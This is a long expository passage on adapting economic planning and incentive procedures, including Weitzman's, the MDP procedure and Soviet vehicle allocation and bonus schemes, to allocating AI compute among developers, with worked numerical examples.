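In Martin Weitzman's 1970 procedure, the centre starts with an overly optimistic estimate of what each firm can do, works out the best plan on that basis, and sends each firm its part as a target. A firm that cannot reach its target replies with the nearest plan it can carry out and its marginal values at that point. The centre then corrects its estimate and issues new targets.

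The correction uses the same straight lines as the earlier proofs. Suppose the authority gives each developer a third of the compute and asks each for 25 units of value. A can produce only 17.53, and reports a marginal value of 0.15. If its returns diminish, its value with x thousand accelerators cannot be more than 17.53 + 0.15(x − 33.3). The authority adds this line to its file on A, and from then on assumes that A can do as well as the lowest line in the file allows. If the authority also reserves at least 10 thousand accelerators for each developer, the procedure runs as follows:

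| Round | Quotas for A, B, C (thousands) | Total value in the targets | Total value the developers can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 75.00 | 35.07 |
| 2 | 80, 10, 10 | 38.57 | 33.42 |
| 3 | 50.0, 32.8, 17.2 | 36.55 | 35.72 |
| 4 | 59.4, 17.1, 23.5 | 35.96 | 35.25 |

In this version, the compute quotas always add up to the stock, and only the output targets are too high to meet. The total of the targets falls from round to round towards 35.76, the true maximum. Weitzman proved that this always happens when returns do not increase, and that in linear models the procedure finishes after a finite number of rounds.

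The amount the developers can produce rises and falls from round to round. The second-round quotas are worse than an equal split, so an authority that had to stop there should not use them. Weitzman suggested that a centre that stops early should choose the best combination of the programmes firms have already reported. In the example, the authority could fall back on the third-round quotas, which yield a value only 0.03 below the best.

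This makes Weitzman's procedure the reverse of Malinvaud's, in which the centre becomes more optimistic with every round. Weitzman hoped that his would need fewer rounds when there are several goods, though the calculations in each round might be harder. He also thought it was closer to how organisations behave, because managers rarely volunteer that they could do more but quickly object to a target they cannot meet. The authority has to begin with estimates that are too high, because the procedure cannot correct an estimate that is too low.

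### A training run with a minimum size

The proofs that these procedures reach the best plan all assume diminishing returns. Andreff remarks that this is an odd assumption for planners, who generally try to bring about increasing returns. The assumption is also doubtful for a developer whose plans depend on one large training run.

Suppose C wants to train a single model, which needs 40 thousand accelerators and is worth 5. Fewer accelerators are worth nothing to C, and extra ones add no value. A and B have the same value functions as before.

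If C gets nothing, the best split gives 62.5 thousand to A and 37.5 thousand to B, for a total value of 31.55. If C gets its 40 thousand, A and B share the other 60 thousand, with 37.5 thousand for A and 22.5 thousand for B. Their combined value falls by 4.09, but C's run adds 5, so the total rises to 32.46 and the authority should give C the 40 thousand.

No price leads to this allocation. C's run is worth 5, so C will pay for 40 thousand accelerators only if the price is at most 0.125 per thousand. At 0.125, A asks for 40 thousand, B for 24 thousand and C for 40 thousand, a total of 104 thousand. Slightly above 0.125, C drops out and demand falls to about 64 thousand. To bring A and B down to 60 thousand, the price would have to be 0.133, and at that price C's run would cost more than it is worth.

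Since 104 thousand is nearly right, an authority might take the missing 4 thousand from A and B. That would give the best allocation here, but the authority could not tell this from the requests alone. If C's run were worth only 4, demand would fall from 120 thousand to 80 thousand as the price rose past 0.1. Making room for C by cutting A and B would then give a total value 0.09 lower than leaving C out.

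Marglin's rule does worse, and so does Heal's, which works in much the same way for a single resource. At equal thirds, C has too little compute for its run, and one more accelerator would not change that, so it truthfully reports a marginal value of zero. The average reported value is 0.08, so with k at 100, C loses 8 thousand accelerators in the first round, which leaves it with 25.3 thousand. It has 18.3 thousand after the second round and none after the sixth. A and B then settle at 62.5 and 37.5 thousand. Total value rises in every round, and no small change can improve the final allocation, but its total value is 0.91 below that of the best allocation.

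A larger starting allocation does not protect C. If A starts with 35 thousand accelerators, B with 22 thousand and C with 43 thousand, C can carry out its run, but more compute would still be worth nothing to it. C therefore loses 9.3 thousand in the first round and can no longer train its model, and the total value drops from 32.05 to 28.25. Weitzman's procedure also fails, because if C reports that it can produce nothing with a third of the stock and that its marginal value is zero, the authority draws a flat line at zero and concludes that C could never produce anything.

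Economists were aware of the problem early. Marglin tried to relax the assumption of diminishing returns in *Decentralized Resource Allocation with a Modicum of Increasing Returns* (1963). Heal (1971), in *Planning, prices and increasing returns*, proposed a procedure that mixes prices with quotas. According to Albert and Hahnel, it finds a local maximum, a plan that no small change can improve, even when returns increase. That is not enough in the example, because the allocation that leaves C with nothing is a local maximum.

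*A Quantity-Quantity Algorithm for Planning under Increasing Returns to Scale* (Cremer 1977) describes a procedure that uses only quantities and reaches the best overall plan, whether or not returns diminish. The planning board proposes quotas and, importantly, firms answer with complete production programmes that they could carry out, not with marginal changes. Albert and Hahnel are therefore also too sweeping when they write that procedures using only prices or only quantities cannot cope with increasing returns.

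### When the authority must ask about whole projects

In the example, only C has to describe a whole project. It reports that it needs 40 thousand accelerators and that the run is worth 5. A and B can keep reporting marginal values, from which the authority can work out how much value they would lose if it made room for C.

When A and B share all 100 thousand accelerators, both report a marginal value of 0.08 per thousand. They report 0.10 when they share 80 thousand, divided 50 to 30, and 0.133 when they share 60 thousand. Because their marginal values rise as they lose compute, losing the first 20 thousand accelerators reduces their combined value by at most 20 × 0.10, or 2, and losing the next 20 thousand reduces it by at most 20 × 0.133, or 2.67. The total loss is therefore at most 4.67. This is less than the value of 5 that C reported, so the authority can include C without learning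 anyone's full value function. If C had reported 4.3, the authority would have had to ask A and B for their marginal values at more allocations in between.

The work grows quickly with the number of large projects, since the authority may have to compare every combination of them. A computer can easily check the 1,024 combinations of ten projects, but thirty projects have more than a billion, and the authority would need a cleverer search. Few developers can attempt the largest training runs, so an authority allocating compute among them would probably have closer to ten projects to compare.

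Many smaller jobs are easier to handle. Weitzman notes that his assumption applies to a firm as a whole, not to each operation within it. A developer with hundreds of experiments can start the most promising first and add others as it gets more compute, so its returns will diminish fairly smoothly even if each experiment needs a fixed number of accelerators. Marginal reports should work well for such developers, and for a public cluster that serves many research groups with small jobs.

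It is less clear which description fits frontier training. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to the resources used in training, support diminishing returns in one sense. They are usually close to power laws, in which each doubling of compute cuts the removable error by about the same percentage. The rest of the error remains no matter how much compute is used. Suppose each doubling cuts the removable error by 5%, and this error is 1 with 10,000 accelerators. Adding another 10,000 cuts it by 0.05, but going from 40,000 to 50,000 cuts it by only 0.015. Such a curve shows no sign of a minimum size.

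But such a curve does not show what a model will earn. A coding agent may be nearly worthless for long tasks if it fails on one step in ten, but may sell well if it fails on one in a thousand. Researchers also disagree about whether particular abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or only seem to because tests score each answer as right or wrong. Error can therefore fall smoothly even if a model's value jumps at some threshold, and the authority cannot tell from scaling laws alone whether such a threshold exists.

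Some thresholds depend on the timetable, because a run that needs 40 thousand accelerators for one quarter can often use 20 thousand for two quarters, if the model fits on the smaller cluster and the developer can wait. In the example, if C gets 20 thousand accelerators in each of two quarters, A and B lose 1.79 in value per quarter, or 3.57 in total. If C gets 40 thousand in one quarter, they lose 4.09. The slower schedule is better as long as the delay reduces the value of C's model by less than 0.52. So before reserving a large block of compute, the authority should ask for the project's value on more than one timetable.

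## Planning procedures when participants misreport, 1971 to 1983

The quota procedures depend on honest reports of marginal value, but developers can get more compute by exaggerating. Marglin's rule, like Heal's for a single resource, changes a developer's compute by k(mᵢ − m̄), where mᵢ is the marginal value it reports and m̄ is the average report. With n developers, raising mᵢ by one raises the average by 1/n, so the developer gets k(1 − 1/n) more compute, whatever the others report. Since developers pay nothing for compute under the rule, each reports the highest figure the authority will accept.

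Suppose the authority in the example accepts reports of up to 0.30. If all three report 0.30, none is above the average, so no compute moves and the procedure stops at the initial equal split.

The outcome is worse still if only A exaggerates. If A reports 0.30 in every round while B and C stay honest, compute flows to A until the marginal values of B and C have also risen to 0.30. With small steps, the allocation settles at 83.3 thousand accelerators for A, 10 thousand for B and 6.7 thousand for C. Its total value is 32.82, 2.25 less than the equal split's.

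### Paying what you report

Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin presented a remedy at a conference in Brussels in 1969, where Malinvaud independently presented a very similar one. Economists call it the MDP procedure, after the three of them. Participants pay according to their own reports and then share the resulting surplus.

The procedure was meant for public goods, which many people can use at once. Accelerators are private goods in this sense, but a set of safety tests that all three developers can run is a public good. One more test is worth the sum of its values to the three, so the authority should keep adding tests until that sum falls to the cost of a test. If c is that cost, and x is the number of tests, the procedure is

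speed at which x grows = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ − c

payment by i = mᵢ × speed − dᵢ × speed².

The authority chooses the surplus shares dᵢ in advance, and they add up to one.

Suppose another test is worth 5 to A, 3 to B and 2 to C, and costs 4. If everyone is honest, the speed is 10 − 4, or 6 tests per month. The developers would pay 30, 18 and 12 a month at their reported values, a total of 60, but the tests cost only 24. If the surplus of 36 is shared equally, each developer gets back 12, so A pays 18, B pays 6 and C pays nothing. Each is better off by 12 a month.

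In general, as in these figures, the payments exactly cover the cost and no honest participant loses at any point. The second property, called individual rationality, matters when participants are free to leave. According to *A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods* (Laffont and Maskin, 1983), the plan also converges to a Pareto optimum, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

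### Adapting the procedure to compute

Economists soon applied the same idea to the exchange of private goods. In *Surplus-Sharing Local Games in Dynamic Exchange Processes*, Tulkens and Zamir (1979) used game theory to study how participants should share the surplus, a question they thought others had neglected.

For compute, the authority can keep Marglin's rule and add payments:

payment by i = mᵢ × (change in xᵢ) − dᵢS.

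The surplus, S, is k times the sum of the squared gaps between the reports and their average. A developer that gives up compute has a negative payment, so it receives money. The payments add up to zero because S is exactly how much more the buyers pay than the sellers receive, so the authority needs no budget of its own.

With k at 100, equal shares and honest reports, S is 0.42 in the first round:

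| Developer | Report | Change in compute (thousands) | Payment at reported value | Share of surplus | Net payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | +5 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | 0.14 | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.06 | −4 | −0.24 | 0.14 | −0.38 | 0.12 |

The net gains differ because marginal values change during a round. A pays 0.15 for each of its 5 thousand accelerators, but the last of them is worth only 0.13 to it. If k were 400, A would lose 0.09 in the first round, so individual rationality holds only for small enough steps.

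The best allocation produces a surplus of 0.69 over the equal split, and with very small steps each developer ends up with a third of it. A pays 1.80 in total, of which B receives 0.55 and C receives 1.25. With these payments, all three developers prefer the best allocation, whereas B and C preferred the equal split without them. The authority can favour a developer by giving it a larger share of the surplus without changing where the compute goes.

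### What a myopic developer reports

Developers can still gain by misreporting. Consider a myopic developer, one that chooses each report for its gain in the current round only. If its true marginal value is vᵢ, it gains

k(vᵢ − mᵢ)(mᵢ − m̄) + dᵢS.

Suppose a developer that is buying compute raises its report slightly. It pays more for everything it buys, but it also buys more and enlarges the surplus. These effects balance when

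vᵢ − mᵢ = [n(1 − 2dᵢ)/(n − 1)] × (mᵢ − m̄).

Telling the truth is optimal only if the left side is zero. This requires dᵢ to be one half, unless the developer's value equals the average report. Since the shares add up to one, everybody can have a half only when there are two participants.

With three developers and equal shares, buyers understate their values and sellers overstate them, much as in haggling. If B and C report honestly, A does best to report 0.131 instead of its true value of 0.15. It then buys 3,750 accelerators instead of 5,000, and its gain rises from 0.14 to 0.16, ignoring the change in marginal values during the round.

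If all three respond to one another in this way, their reports reach a Nash equilibrium:

| Developer | True marginal value | Equilibrium report | Change if all are honest (thousands) | Change in equilibrium (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.133 | +5.0 | +3.3 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.093 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| C | 0.060 | 0.073 | −4.0 | −2.7 |

The average report is still 0.10, because the understatement and the overstatements cancel. Each report's gap from the average is two thirds of the true gap. Compute therefore moves in the right proportions, at two thirds of the speed under honest reporting, and stops only when the true marginal values are equal. The authority could restore the original speed by raising k from 100 to 150.

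When n developers have equal shares, the reported gaps are (n − 1)/(2n − 3) of the true ones. This fraction falls towards one half as n grows, so the procedure always runs at least half as fast as it would with truthful reports. When shares are unequal, the reported gaps are no longer proportional to the true ones, but with three developers the total value still rises in every small step as long as no share exceeds five sixths.

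Malinvaud suggested in 1971 that the original procedure for public goods would converge even if participants lied. Roberts (1979), in *Incentives in planning procedures for the provision of public goods*, proved that it does, though more slowly, if participants play the Nash equilibrium at every instant. In the example with safety tests, each developer understates its value by 1, so the reports are 4, 2 and 1, and the speed drops from 6 to 3. With n participants, the speed drops to 1/(n − 1) of the honest speed, so with ten participants the procedure would run at one ninth of the honest speed. The procedure does much better when allocating compute, because compute has sellers as well as buyers. Everyone pays for a public good, so everyone tends to understate its value and the errors add up.

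Schoumaker (1977), in *Strategic Behaviour in Planning Procedures with Private Goods*, took up misreporting for goods of the same kind as compute.

These results assume that participants find the equilibrium. Laffont and Maskin point out that participants must either know each other's preferences or reach the equilibrium by adjusting their reports. Adjustment may not work for public goods. Green and Laffont (1978), in *An Incentive Compatible Planning Procedure for Public Good Production*, remark that the equilibrium is unstable when participants adjust in separate steps. Adjustment works better in the compute version. A developer's best report depends only on its own value and the sum of the other reports, so the authority could publish the average report and let everyone revise. If all three developers first report truthfully, two revisions bring them within 0.0003 of their equilibrium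 reports.

A very cautious developer would tell the truth anyway. An honest developer gains dᵢS, which cannot be negative, whereas any lie risks a loss. If A reports 0.133 and the others unexpectedly report 0.158, A has to sell accelerators for less than they are worth to it and loses 0.014. Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin proved that telling the truth gives the best guaranteed result in the original procedure. But a large AI company is unlikely to plan only for the worst case when it has a fair idea of what its rivals will report.

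### Making the truth a dominant strategy

In 1981 the economists Fujigaki and Sato found a version of the MDP procedure for public goods in which truth is a dominant strategy for myopic participants. They changed how fast the plan responds to the reports. Let X be the amount by which the reported values exceed the cost, and let f(X) be the speed. A participant then gains

(vᵢ − mᵢ)f(X) + dᵢXf(X).

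For truth to be the best report, the effect of a small lie has to be zero, which requires

(1 − dᵢ)f(X) = dᵢXf′(X),

where f′ is the slope of f. Everyone faces the same f, so everyone must have the same share, 1/n. The equation then becomes Xf′(X) = (n − 1)f(X), and its solution is f(X) = aXⁿ⁻¹, where a is any positive number. (If X is negative, the plan moves at the same speed in the other direction.) With two participants this is the original procedure.

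With three participants, the speed depends on the square of X. In the example with safety tests, if a is 1, honest reports give a speed of 36 and A gains 72. A would gain only 66.7 by reporting 4 instead of 5, and 65.3 by reporting 6. Under the original procedure, reporting 4 would have raised its gain from 12 to 13.3.

Fujigaki and Sato's version fixes the shares at 1/n, so the planner can no longer use them to influence distribution, for example to help a poorer participant. In 1976 Paul Champsaur proved that by choosing the shares in the original procedure, a planner can reach any Pareto optimum that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. Economists call this property neutrality.

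Their procedure also becomes very slow near the optimum. With ten participants, the speed is proportional to the ninth power of X, so halving X cuts the speed by a factor of 512. If the combined marginal value falls steadily as the good expands, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about 256 times as long as the procedure has already run. A large value of *a* speeds up the start but does not prevent the later slowdown.

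Laffont and Maskin showed that the slowdown also occurs with formulas other than Fujigaki and Sato's. They began by characterising every smooth procedure for public goods in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for myopic participants. In these procedures, the speed must never fall when a participant's reported value rises, and each participant must pay for the extra speed its report causes, with each small increment priced at the report that produced it. The planner can also adjust a participant's payment by any amount that depends only on the others' reports. Groves payments, covered later, work on the same principle.

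The payments can balance only if the speed rule is a sum of parts, each of which ignores one participant's report. The original rule, in which speed equals X, meets this condition. With three participants, a planner can therefore combine it with balanced payments that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, but some participants may then lose during the procedure. If nobody is to lose, then for a very broad class of rules the speed near the optimum can depend only on powers of X of at least n − 1.

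In Green and Laffont's 1978 procedure, the amount of the public good rises at a constant speed as long as the reported values exceed the cost, so the procedure reaches the optimum in a finite time. A participant whose report changes the direction of the plan makes an extra payment, and everyone shares the proceeds. Reporting truthfully is the dominant strategy for myopic participants if they ignore their own small effect on that rebate. Green and Laffont accepted that some participants may end up worse off than at the start, and they discuss the possibility of bankruptcy. A government could impose such a procedure, but a voluntary pool of compute would probably lose members.

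The conflict over distribution is less severe with two participants. Laffont and Maskin describe a large family of two-person procedures in which telling the truth is a dominant strategy, payments balance, and neither participant is made worse off at any point. By choosing among these procedures, the planner can get arbitrarily close to giving either participant the whole gain. The original MDP procedure with equal shares is one member of the family.

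### Trading compute in pairs

Misreporting causes no problem when there are only two participants, so an authority allocating compute can treat each pair of developers separately. Suppose developers i and j trade (k/n)(mᵢ − mⱼ) accelerators at the average of their reported values, mᵢ and mⱼ, and the developer with the higher report buys. Developer i's trades then add up to k(mᵢ − m̄), where m̄ is the average report across all developers, so each developer gains or loses the same amount of compute as under Marglin's rule.

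A developer's gain from trading with j is

(k/2n) × [(vᵢ − mⱼ)² − (vᵢ − mᵢ)²].

A developer's own report appears only in the last term, which is smallest when the report is truthful. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy for a myopic developer, regardless of how many other developers take part. An honest developer never loses in a small step, the payments balance, and the procedure does not slow down as it would for a public good.

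In the first round of the example, A buys 2 thousand accelerators from B at 0.12 and 3 thousand from C at 0.105. B buys 1 thousand from C at 0.075. If A reported 0.14 or 0.16, its gain would fall from 0.195 to 0.192 (again ignoring the change in marginal values during the round).

Such a scheme would suit accelerators because one developer's gain in compute is another's loss, so the total change can be split into two-party trades. A safety test that everyone uses cannot be divided this way. However, the authority can no longer choose how the surplus is shared, because the midpoint prices determine how much each developer gains.

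Participants can also collude. Laffont and Maskin proved that no smooth procedure for public goods that reaches a Pareto optimum can withstand manipulation by coalitions, even coalitions of two. Trading in pairs is also vulnerable to collusion. If B reports 0.10 instead of 0.09, B loses 0.003 and A loses 0.018, but C gains 0.012 because it sells more to B at a higher price. B and C could share their net gain if they had a common investor, or if C paid B privately.

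### Developers who look ahead

All these proofs of truthfulness depend on myopia. Laffont and Maskin adopted the assumption because earlier work, starting with Leonid Hurwicz, had shown that when participants care about the final outcome, no procedure can always reach a Pareto optimum and also make truth-telling a dominant strategy. Green and Laffont explain that myopia helps because a participant's value is practically a straight line over a very small change, so the planner needs to know only one number about it.

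A developer that looks ahead to later rounds can save money by reporting less at first and buying more slowly. Under trading in pairs, for example, A pays B 0.12 per thousand accelerators in the first round, but the price later approaches 0.10. If the rounds allocate real compute, A loses some value while it waits. If they only settle a plan for the next quarter, A loses nothing by waiting until the deadline.

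*Strategic Behavior in Decentralized Planning Procedures* (Laroque and Champsaur, 1982) studies the MDP procedure when participants consider the effect of their answers over a whole period, from time 0 to T. When T is large and the goods are private, every Nash equilibrium is close to a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone trades at the same price and takes it as given. If the goods are public, the outcome is close to a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each participant pays a personal price equal to its own marginal value. In both cases the planner loses any significant influence over the distribution of income.

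A rough calculation for compute shows why the horizon matters. To move from an equal split to the best allocation, A has to gain 16.7 thousand accelerators, while B gives up 3.3 thousand and C gives up 13.3 thousand. If they spread these changes evenly over T rounds and k is 100, A's report has to exceed the average by only 0.167/T. With a hundred rounds that is less than 0.002, so A can buy all it wants at close to the going price. B and C can likewise sell at close to that price, and none of the three has much power over it.

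The surplus shrinks too, because it depends on the squares of the gaps. Over T rounds it totals about 4.67/T, or about 0.05 for 100 rounds, compared with 0.69 under honest reports and small steps. The authority can still announce any shares, but there is almost no surplus to divide.

The final allocation of compute is the same, but the division of gains differs. The next table shows each developer's gain relative to an equal split without payments. The gains in each column add up to 0.69, apart from rounding, and are calculated assuming small steps.

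| Developer | MDP, honest reports, equal shares | MDP, myopic misreporting, equal shares | Trading in pairs, honest reports | MDP, far-sighted reporting over a long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

B suffers most from far-sighted reporting. It starts with nearly the right amount of compute, so it has little to trade and depends on its share of the surplus. Even if the authority tried to support B by giving it the whole surplus, B would end up with about 0.02 under far-sighted reporting.

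The authority still controls the starting allocation. At a price of 0.10, moving 10 thousand accelerators from A's starting allocation to C's is worth 1.0 to C, more than the entire surplus. Developers who understand this will lobby over the starting allocation, and may well care more about it than about the rules for the later rounds.

### Which assumption fits AI developers

The assumption of myopia fits the largest AI developers poorly. They plan training runs and supply contracts many months ahead, and they can afford to hire people to study the authority's rules. Because there are few of them, each can also see that its report affects later prices. This effect is easy to calculate when the authority has announced k and the surplus shares in advance. If this quarter's reports influence next quarter's starting allocation, developers also have to consider effects across quarters, including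 the ratchet effect known from Soviet planning.

The assumption is more plausible for a public cluster with hundreds of small research groups, because a group that wants a few accelerators for next week has little to gain from an elaborate reporting strategy. But such groups often have no money for compute, and all the remedies described here depend on payments.

Far-sighted developers might not behave as they do in Laroque and Champsaur's limit, either, because that result requires a long horizon and a quarter has room for only thirteen weekly rounds. If the developers in the example spread their trades evenly over thirteen rounds, the surplus would still be 0.36, about half of what honest reports would produce, so the authority would keep some influence over who gains. Waiting to buy is also risky, because a new experimental result can change what compute is worth to a developer from one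 week to the next.

An authority dealing with frontier developers should probably expect reporting between the two cases, but closer to the far-sighted one. It can still hope to end up near the best allocation if returns diminish and the procedure runs to the end, but it should not treat the reports made before then as true marginal values. In the example, a far-sighted A might report about 0.11 in the first of the thirteen rounds, when its true marginal value is 0.15.

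Stopping early also forfeits more value. With honest reports, the total value is within 0.03 of the best after five rounds. If the developers instead spread their trades evenly over the quarter, the total is still 0.17 short halfway through. An authority can limit the delay by using a larger k and fewer rounds, but if k is too large, the allocations overshoot and developers may lose money in a round.

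## What Soviet planning showed about targets and hoarding

Soviet enterprises had strong reason to look ahead, because they dealt with the same planners year after year and knew that this year's figures would affect next year's targets. Their planners relied on material balances rather than any of the procedures described so far. A material balance compares the expected supply of a good with the requests for it, in physical units such as tonnes.

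### A few rounds of balancing

If requests for steel exceeded planned output, Gosplan, the state planning commission, could cut the requests or plan for more steel. But making steel takes coal, machinery and railway wagons, and making those takes steel. Suppose each tonne of steel produced uses up 0.4 tonnes in making these inputs, and all other users need 100 thousand tonnes. A plan for 100 thousand tonnes then falls 40 thousand short, a plan for 140 thousand falls 16 thousand short, and supply matches demand only at about 167 thousand.

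If the figures are honest, each round removes 60% of the shortage, so the rounds converge. But according to Andreff, Soviet planners' questionnaires were so burdensome that they had time for far fewer rounds than a consistent plan needed. Many plans never became final. In *Allocation under Dictatorship* (2005), a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, Gregory and Harrison report that ministries labelled their plans "draft" or "preliminary" because any superior could still change them. In 1946 the aviation minister complained that it was "better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". Historians searching the ministries' files have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939.

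Dividing a fixed stock of accelerators is simpler than planning steel, because one developer's compute does not go into making another's. A closer parallel is the Soviet distribution of vehicles in the 1930s, which *The Wheels of A Command Economy* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2001) reconstructs from secret files. Vehicles were scarce, fairly uniform and made in only a few factories. A committee of three Politburo members, headed by Prime Minister Molotov, divided them up each quarter. Central allocation should have worked at least as well for vehicles as for any other good.

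The figures for cars in the first quarter of 1932 kept changing:

| Recipient | First draft | Revised draft | Approved plan | Delivery plan | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 170 | 41 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Large-scale industry | 45 | 20 | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Leningrad | 25 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Ukraine | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| All recipients | 500 | 212 | 212 | 301 | 242 |

Expected car output fell by more than half, partly recovered, and then fell short again. When the forecast improved, Leningrad, Moscow and large-scale industry took more than half of the extra cars, apparently because they knew when the committee was meeting. Leningrad later lost its gains, but large-scale industry kept its 50 cars, five more than in the first draft, because it was under the same administration as the car factories, which chose whom to supply first. If an authority lets one developer run a shared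 cluster, that developer may similarly put its own work first.

The leadership also overrode its own plans. In February 1933 the Politburo gave a single harvest commission 525 of the 550 cars due that quarter. By 1940, special decrees accounted for about a quarter of all vehicles allocated.

### Padded requests and hidden trucks

Organisations had to pay for their vehicles, but money seldom limited how many they got. In 1933 one large transport company could spend only half of its vehicle budget because there were too few vehicles to buy. Organisations therefore asked for far more than they could expect to get. The Ministry of Heavy Industry once requested 40,000 vehicles, the entire planned output according to Lazarev and Gregory, and then reduced its request to 16,000. The Ministry of Agriculture reduced its request from 22,000 to 16,000. Gosplan complained that the requests had no connection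 to investment plans.

Some organisations did give reasons, typically that they had X tonnes of gravel to move each day and one truck could move Y, so they needed X/Y trucks. A developer can similarly divide the number of calculations in a planned training run by the number one accelerator can perform in the time available. This shows how much compute the plan requires, but not whether the plan is worth carrying out.

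In 1932 organisations received on average 15% of the vehicles they asked for. The figure rose to 40% in the third quarter of 1934 and 88% in the second quarter of 1937, but fell to 47% at the end of that year, when supply dropped. Output had grown tenfold by mid-1937, though Lazarev and Gregory doubt that this alone explains the improvement. By then planners mostly made small changes to existing shares, so an outrageous request no longer gained an organisation much. This probably reduced exaggeration, but it also made it harder for an organisation to get more vehicles when its needs really had grown.

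Even in the worst shortages, some organisations asked for little because small requests were more likely to be granted. But an organisation that got everything it asked for could no longer blame a failed plan on a lack of transport.

Organisations also held on to vehicles that the government wanted to reassign. In January 1933 the government told a transport company to give 63 trucks to the Ministry of Water Transport. Six months later the ministry had received none of them, because the company had hidden them in local organisations. In Moscow, inspectors found that at least 18 of 113 organisations were using vehicles meant for enterprises elsewhere, mainly to earn cash. Such checks were sporadic, and the planners never had a clear picture of who had the vehicles.

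Productive capacity was just as easy to hide. Gregory and Harrison report that ministries often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly setting tougher ones for their own enterprises.

### Paying managers to declare what they can do

In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a bonus scheme meant to reveal hidden capacity, which Weitzman explained in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Under the old system, planners set a target and paid a bonus for exceeding it, so managers argued for low targets. Under the new one, planners suggested a tentative target and the manager then declared his own. His bonus rose by b for each unit he added to the tentative target. It rose by a, which was smaller than b, for each unit he produced above his declared target, and fell by c, which was larger than b, for each unit he fell short.

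Suppose the tentative target is 100, the enterprise can produce 120, and a, b and c are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The manager then earns the following on top of the basic bonus:

| Declared target | Earned by declaring | Earned or lost on the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| 120 | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| 140 | +16 | −12 | 4 |

The manager earns the most by declaring the true figure, 120. For each extra unit he declares up to 120, he gains 0.4 and loses only the 0.2 he would have received for exceeding the target. For each unit he declares above 120, he still gains 0.4 but incurs a penalty of 0.6.

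If a manager who is unsure of his capacity raises the target by one unit, he gains b − a if he can meet it and loses c − b if he cannot. He should therefore choose the target that he has a probability of (c − b)/(c − a) of meeting. This probability is one half in the example, and would be three quarters if c were 1.0. For an enterprise whose output is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 140, this change would lower the best target to declare from 120 to 110.

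Planners can therefore make targets more cautious or more ambitious by changing the three rates. Weitzman recommended basing b on the value of a promised unit, a on the value of an unexpected extra unit, and c on the loss from an unexpected shortfall. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

An authority allocating compute could ask developers to declare the training result they expect, such as a score on an agreed test, or the share of time they will keep their accelerators busy. If developers declared their expected use honestly, the authority could lend out the compute they did not expect to need.

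However, Weitzman assumed that the enterprise's inputs were fixed. If the authority gives more compute to developers that declare higher targets, developers have a new reason to exaggerate. Suppose each extra unit declared brings a developer compute worth 0.3. Leaving aside any effect of that compute on its results, a developer that overstates its capacity by one unit gains 0.7 and loses 0.6 in penalties. The authority would have to raise c above 0.7 to make an accurate target the developer's best choice again.

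### When this year's result sets next year's target

The scheme also assumes that managers do not worry about future targets. In practice, planners tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output, which gave managers a reason to hold back output. Economists call the planners' practice the ratchet principle and the resulting incentive the ratchet effect. Weitzman expected the new scheme to reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because planners were supposed to fix their figures for five years. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) later modelled an enterprise that weighs a higher bonus now against tougher targets later.

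Suppose next year's tentative target always equals this year's output. If the enterprise declares and produces 120 from the first year, it earns 8 that year and nothing afterwards, because its tentative target is now 120. If it declares and produces 100 every year until the last, then 120, it also earns 8, so working at full capacity earlier brings no extra bonus.

Suppose a manager values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Producing one more unit earns him 0.4 now but reduces next year's reward by an amount he values at 0.36 today, which leaves a net reward of 0.04. If he values the effort of producing the unit at 0.1, he will not produce it. He will declare 100 and produce 100, so his declaration will be accurate, but the planners will never find out that he could have produced 20 more. If they moved the target only a quarter of the way towards each result, his net reward over a long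 horizon would be 0.12, just enough to justify the effort.

Grigoriadis, in a set of lecture slides, blames the ratchet effect for the scheme's failure in practice.

The obvious remedy is for planners to promise not to raise targets after a good year. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) examines what happens when they cannot make such a promise. In its model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner sets one bonus scheme for the first period and a new one for the second. Because bonuses are costly, a planner who learns that the firm's productivity is high will offer second-period terms that leave it no profit. A high-productivity firm can prevent this by producing only as much in the first period as a low-productivity firm would. It will do so if the profit it gives up in the first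 period is smaller than the profit it protects in the second.

The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus. In the paper's example, where costs rise with the square of output, a highly productive firm is certain to reveal itself only if this bonus is at least

s × √(δH/(H − L)).

Here s is the value of a unit of output to the planner after allowing for the cost of raising money, H and L are what the two types of firm would produce at the same bonus, and δ is the weight the firm gives to the second period. With δ at 0.9, the bonus has to be 1.34 times s if the productive firm would produce twice as much as the other, and 2.12 times s if it would produce only 25% more. Capacity is therefore hardest to uncover when the firms are nearly alike, although the planner then has less to learn.

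Freixas and colleagues show that a planner who can commit to future terms always does at least as well as one who cannot. But planners can change their minds, their successors may not feel bound by their promises, and writing a plan that covers every contingency takes a lot of work.

More recent evidence suggests that the ratchet effect depends on competition. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), the effect was substantial without competition in the labour market but almost disappeared once competition was introduced. Similarly, a developer that can rent accelerators elsewhere has less to fear if one public cluster tightens its allocation. Under a legal limit on total compute, it could not make up the difference by renting.

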